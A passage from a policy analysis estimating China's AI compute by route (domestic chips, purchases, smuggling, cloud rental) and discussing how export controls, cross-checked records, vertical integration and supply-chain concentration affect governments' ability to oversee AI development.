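Here s is the share of lost chips that the developer replaces. If a closure cuts off its access to 100,000 chips and it finds 70,000 elsewhere, s is 0.7 and the net loss is 30,000. Only chips it gets because of the closure count as replacements, so if it would have bought those 70,000 anyway, the net loss is 100,000.

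Open-weight models and access to other labs' models come on top of this sum, as capability without the chips used to train them.

### China's compute by route

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates each route for the country as a whole, mostly up to the end of 2025:

| Route | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
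| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Rented chips | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

The low and high ends of the range for the total are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. China's true total would be near either extreme only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 million to 4 million. The errors may not be fully independent, since a chip missing from a Malaysian data centre could be counted in both the smuggling and the rental estimates.

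Rental is the largest route, and its size is the least certain. ChinaTalk simulated it from tender documents and press reports, with a multiplier for undiscovered deals. It also asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure estimates all the compute available for commercial rent worldwide, so it is a ceiling rather than a plausible value, and King thinks the true amount is probably near the lower figure. Using 670,000 instead of ChinaTalk's figure would put China's total at about 2.5 million.

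Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median of 660,000 diverted chips. Two cases, Megaspeed and the $2.5 billion server prosecution, account for almost nine tenths of the smuggled compute that Epoch AI could trace to specific allegations. Both cases were unproven at the time of publication.

ChinaTalk's companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, provides a rough check on the total. It estimates what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrives at 2.8 million. The article calls this method less precise and acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. A second rough check comes from a reader's comment on the first article, which cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second at the end of 2025. In 16-bit arithmetic,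 that equals 1.6 million H100s, a little less than ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for the three routes that bring chips into China. In 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only 0.8 million.

### China's share of world compute

ChinaTalk's total is about 14% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, with a range of 9% to 24%. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Rented chips account for about five percentage points of the difference and smuggled chips for two. Chips from smaller Chinese designers that Epoch AI did not count, such as Alibaba's T-Head, account for another point.

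Counts of chip ownership assign rented chips to the cloud company. By that count OpenAI would have almost no compute, although it was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Ownership figures help identify who could switch the chips off, but they are a poor guide to how much compute a developer has access to.

Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data in April (*Changelog*, 2026). Counting them at its median estimate would raise the Chinese share to between 8% and 9%. A third method uses customs records to follow where chips went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made. This method also misses chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

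### What closing a route removes

Closing a purchase route affects only future supply, whereas closing the rental route takes away compute that developers are already using. The following table assumes that Washington ended all of it, which the November remote-access rule does not do, and shows how the loss depends on what developers find instead:

| Replacement | Amount (H100-equivalents) | s | Net loss | Loss as share of China's total |
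|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Extra smuggling equal to a whole year at Epoch AI's 2025 rate | 480,000 | 0.47 | 546,000 | 19% |
| The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 0.58 | 426,000 | 15% |
| All the H200s and MI325Xs approved for China by May 2026 | 879,000 | 0.86 | 147,000 | 5% |

Two of these replacements depend on decisions in Washington and Beijing rather than on evasion. If the United States ended every rental, Beijing could respond by letting in chips that Washington had already approved for export, and those shipments would undo most of the effect.

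The H20 ban of April 2025 gives some evidence of how large s can be. ChinaTalk estimates that China had bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to 224,000 H100s. Over about five quarters, that is 300,000 chips per quarter, equivalent to 45,000 H100s. In the three months after the ban, Chinese buyers obtained at least $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips, equivalent to 44,000 H100s. The smuggled chips therefore provided about as much arithmetic capacity as the ban had removed. But the H20 was valuable for its memory bandwidth, and even if each smuggled chip had twice the bandwidth of an H20, they would have replaced only about 16% of the lost bandwidth.

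These figures overstate replacement in one respect, because smugglers were already active in 2024 and would have sold some of the chips even without the ban. They also leave out rental. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese companies steadily moved more training to data centres abroad after the ban. For training, s may well have been close to 1, while for inference it was probably much lower.

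Rented chips are also imperfect replacements for owned ones. Tom's Hardware lists limited allocations, queues and less freedom to customise the system as drawbacks. Rented chips still seem suitable for large-scale training, since the chips mainly need fast links to one another, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train models this way. ChinaTalk doubts this because of delays between China and the data centres. A more serious limit than those delays is that the million or so rented chips are spread over many sites and customers.

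Closing two routes together can remove more compute than closing each alone would remove in total. Suppose Chinese developers could replace half of the compute they lost if either rental or diversion were closed, 30% through the other route and 20% elsewhere. They would lose 513,000 H100-equivalents if only rental were closed and 226,000 if only diversion were closed, which add up to 739,000. If both were closed, they could replace only the 20% available elsewhere and would lose about 1.18 million.

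### Checking one layer's records against another's

Controls also reinforce each other when records from one layer expose a false claim at another. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. In Megaspeed's case, import records showed at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's own inspections found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 was visible only by comparing the two. It doesn't prove that the missing GPUs went to China, and Megaspeed denies diverting any.

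Regulators could build similar checks at every stage of the supply chain. Equipment controls keep advanced fabrication in a few countries, so officials can count new chips at the factory. Chip licences extend that count to data centres, because exporters now have to ask who a data centre's customers are. Jones Day notes that under these rules "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter gains little by choosing not to find out.

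A regulator can in turn use cloud records to check what a lab declares. A training run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, half the American states' threshold, takes about 35 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. If a lab declared such a run but its provider had billed it for 80 million H100-hours, the regulator could ask what the other 45 million were for. The lab might have a good answer, since experiments often use more compute than the final run.

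The provider could also be lying, and power data can help check its claims. If the provider says it rented the lab 16,250 H100s for 90 days and had no other customers at that site, the site should draw about 25 megawatts. A reading of 50 megawatts would suggest undeclared machines, though not necessarily accelerators.

These comparisons work because different companies keep the records, so several of them would have to lie consistently to sustain a false account. But someone has to bring the records together. In the United States, export reports go to BIS, grid applications in most of Texas go to ERCOT, and California's incident reports go to a state emergency office. None of these bodies is responsible for comparing the records.

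### Where controls work against each other

Jensen Huang argues that selling chips to China slows the growth of a Chinese alternative. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to accelerate as American controls tightened, and that developers are adapting more models to Chinese hardware. That timing fits his argument, though Beijing was also promoting domestic chips for its own reasons.

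In the short run, however, American chips add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's, because Huawei already sells everything it can make. Any benefit to Washington would have to come later, from lower Chinese investment. If China received all 879,000 approved chips and Huawei's output then stayed 10% below its 2026 level, a loss of about 88,000 H100-equivalents a year, it would take ten years for the lost output to offset the imports. A larger effect on Huawei would shorten that period, but the purchases also have to continue, and Beijing has been limiting them.

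IFP, an American think tank, points out that when factories cannot make more chips, selling chips to China also leaves fewer for other buyers. The January 2026 licensing rule was meant to prevent this for American customers.

Rental creates a different conflict because it gives Chinese developers access to better chips than they may buy, but leaves those chips where an American order could cut them off. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. This cluster is about 45 times the new licensing threshold and enough for a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run in under three months. Losing it in a crisis would hurt a developer much more than losing the right to order chips for the following year.

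Tan sets out the argument for holding this lever in reserve, which is that a government can pull it "only once". After a cut-off, customers would look for suppliers that Washington could not reach. A government can use the lever in smaller steps, as BIS now can by deciding licences case by case. But each refusal would warn other customers, and the leverage would weaken anyway as Huawei's output grew. In the meantime, the tenant could train models and keep their weights after the rental ended.

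Foreign customers' access to US cloud providers also gives the United States information, because American surveillance law allows the government to collect data on foreigners from those providers. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries for this reason. Since the November rule covers only rentals abroad, some customers might move to American sites, where officials could watch them more easily. Congress could prevent this move by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would also cover rentals in the United States.

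Stopping Chinese companies from renting advanced chips makes chip licences more valuable in negotiations, because a company that can rent Blackwell chips has little reason to want permission to buy an H200. But stricter checks could lead foreign data centres to choose Chinese accelerators, though Tan notes that China currently has very few to export.

### When one company covers several layers

There are fewer independent records when companies expand into neighbouring layers. Google designs its own accelerators with Broadcom, runs a cloud and trains models. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, equal to about half of Google's total TPU compute at the end of 2025. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly less than half of Google's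 compute, including the compute that serves DeepMind's models to cloud customers.

Other labs are moving in the same direction. OpenAI has ordered chips of its own design, and Epoch AI reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic are interested in owning compute. For now, the leading American labs differ greatly in who else could confirm what they do:

| Lab | Main chip designers | Who owns the data centres | Outside company with usage records |
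|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nvidia | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Yes |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Nvidia | Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI | Yes |
| Meta | Nvidia | Mostly Meta, some cloud companies | For rented compute only |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Mostly SpaceXAI | Little or none |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google | None |

Vertical integration makes oversight easier when a regulator has legal power over the company and wants complete information. Google could match each of its TPUs to a building, a job and a model, but a regulator that wanted the same information about OpenAI would have to combine records from a chip designer and several cloud providers. Responsibility is also clearer, because Google can't blame a separate supplier.

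When one company owns both the lab and the cloud it trains on, a regulator loses a way to check the lab's claims. If DeepMind understated the size of a training run, Google itself would hold the cloud records that could disprove the figure. Outsiders could still estimate Google's chip count from Broadcom's shipments and its sites' power use from utility data, but neither would show what the chips were doing. A regulator could reduce the problem by having an outside auditor copy the usage logs as jobs run and keep the copies.

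Financial ties can weaken a check even between separate companies. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to buy any capacity CoreWeave's customers left unused, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. The same month, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. A supplier with such commitments loses money if it refuses to serve a customer or reports it, much like the cloud companies that invest in the labs they serve. The supplier also has more power to impose conditions, such as location checks.

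A cloud provider that competes with a lab may be more likely to report its violations than one that has invested in it. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year for compute in its Colossus data centres. SpaceXAI would risk that income by reporting Anthropic, but it would also gain if its rival got into trouble, so it has less reason than an investor to hide a violation. Because SpaceXAI is a rival, Anthropic may also want to limit what it can see.

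### Keeping the supply chain concentrated

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) makes the most direct argument for preserving these links. It lists 15 ways in which governments might lose the ability to stop AI development, which they may later decide is necessary, though it does not call for them to stop it now. It rates five of the 15, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, as almost impossible to reverse. It rates losing track of new chip production as "difficult" to reverse.

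Barnett's plan would combine most of the controls in the supply chain. Governments would forbid training above a compute threshold, gather large clusters into monitored data centres and track every new chip to make sure it went to one of them. They would also restrict research that made the threshold less effective, and each country would verify what the others did. To keep the plan possible, he recommends controls on chipmaking equipment and fewer direct chip sales to small buyers, who could rent from large clouds instead. At a minimum, he would allow equipment to spread only to countries likely to accept later inspection.

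He argues for acting early because nobody knows where the point of no return is. A government can relax a control on lithography machines later, but it can't easily recover machines or find chips that have spread to hundreds of owners. He says the measures would cost relatively little today.

One objection is that this burden falls on everyone outside the present supply chain. ASML, TSMC and the largest cloud providers could charge more if policy protected them from competitors. Universities and small companies would always have to rent computing power, and countries without chip factories would depend on those that have them. Governments that host these companies could also use their position for other purposes, such as winning a trade dispute. Buyers have reason to worry about this, given China's experience with chips and Europe's with rare earths.

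The plan also has a political weakness. One of the 15 dangers Barnett lists is that AI companies become powerful enough to block restrictions. Sending more customers to a few hyperscalers, some of which train frontier models themselves, would increase their revenue and influence. Those companies would then resist any later attempt to open the market, so concentration may be harder to reverse than his argument assumes.

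Inspection depends more on the number of places than on the number of companies, which answers part of the objection. Inspectors need to count chips at a small number of factories, and it matters little whether one designer or twenty ordered them. Governments could therefore encourage competitors to Nvidia without losing track of production. Similarly, small firms could own chips and keep them in a shared, monitored building instead of renting from Google. A few more factories in Arizona or Japan would add little to the inspectors' work and would make the supply less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan.

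This does not help countries that have no factories or cannot get equipment, and China is the most important of them for any agreement. Barnett's plan relies on Chinese cooperation, but the controls that keep production concentrated give Beijing a strong reason to build factories that foreign inspectors may never enter. Those factories still make few AI chips by world standards, so production remains concentrated. If that changes, Washington may have to offer something in return for inspection. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up weapons and accepted inspectors. A comparable offer on chips would let China have more compute, and American officials would have to decide how much to concede for a reliable count of SMIC's output.
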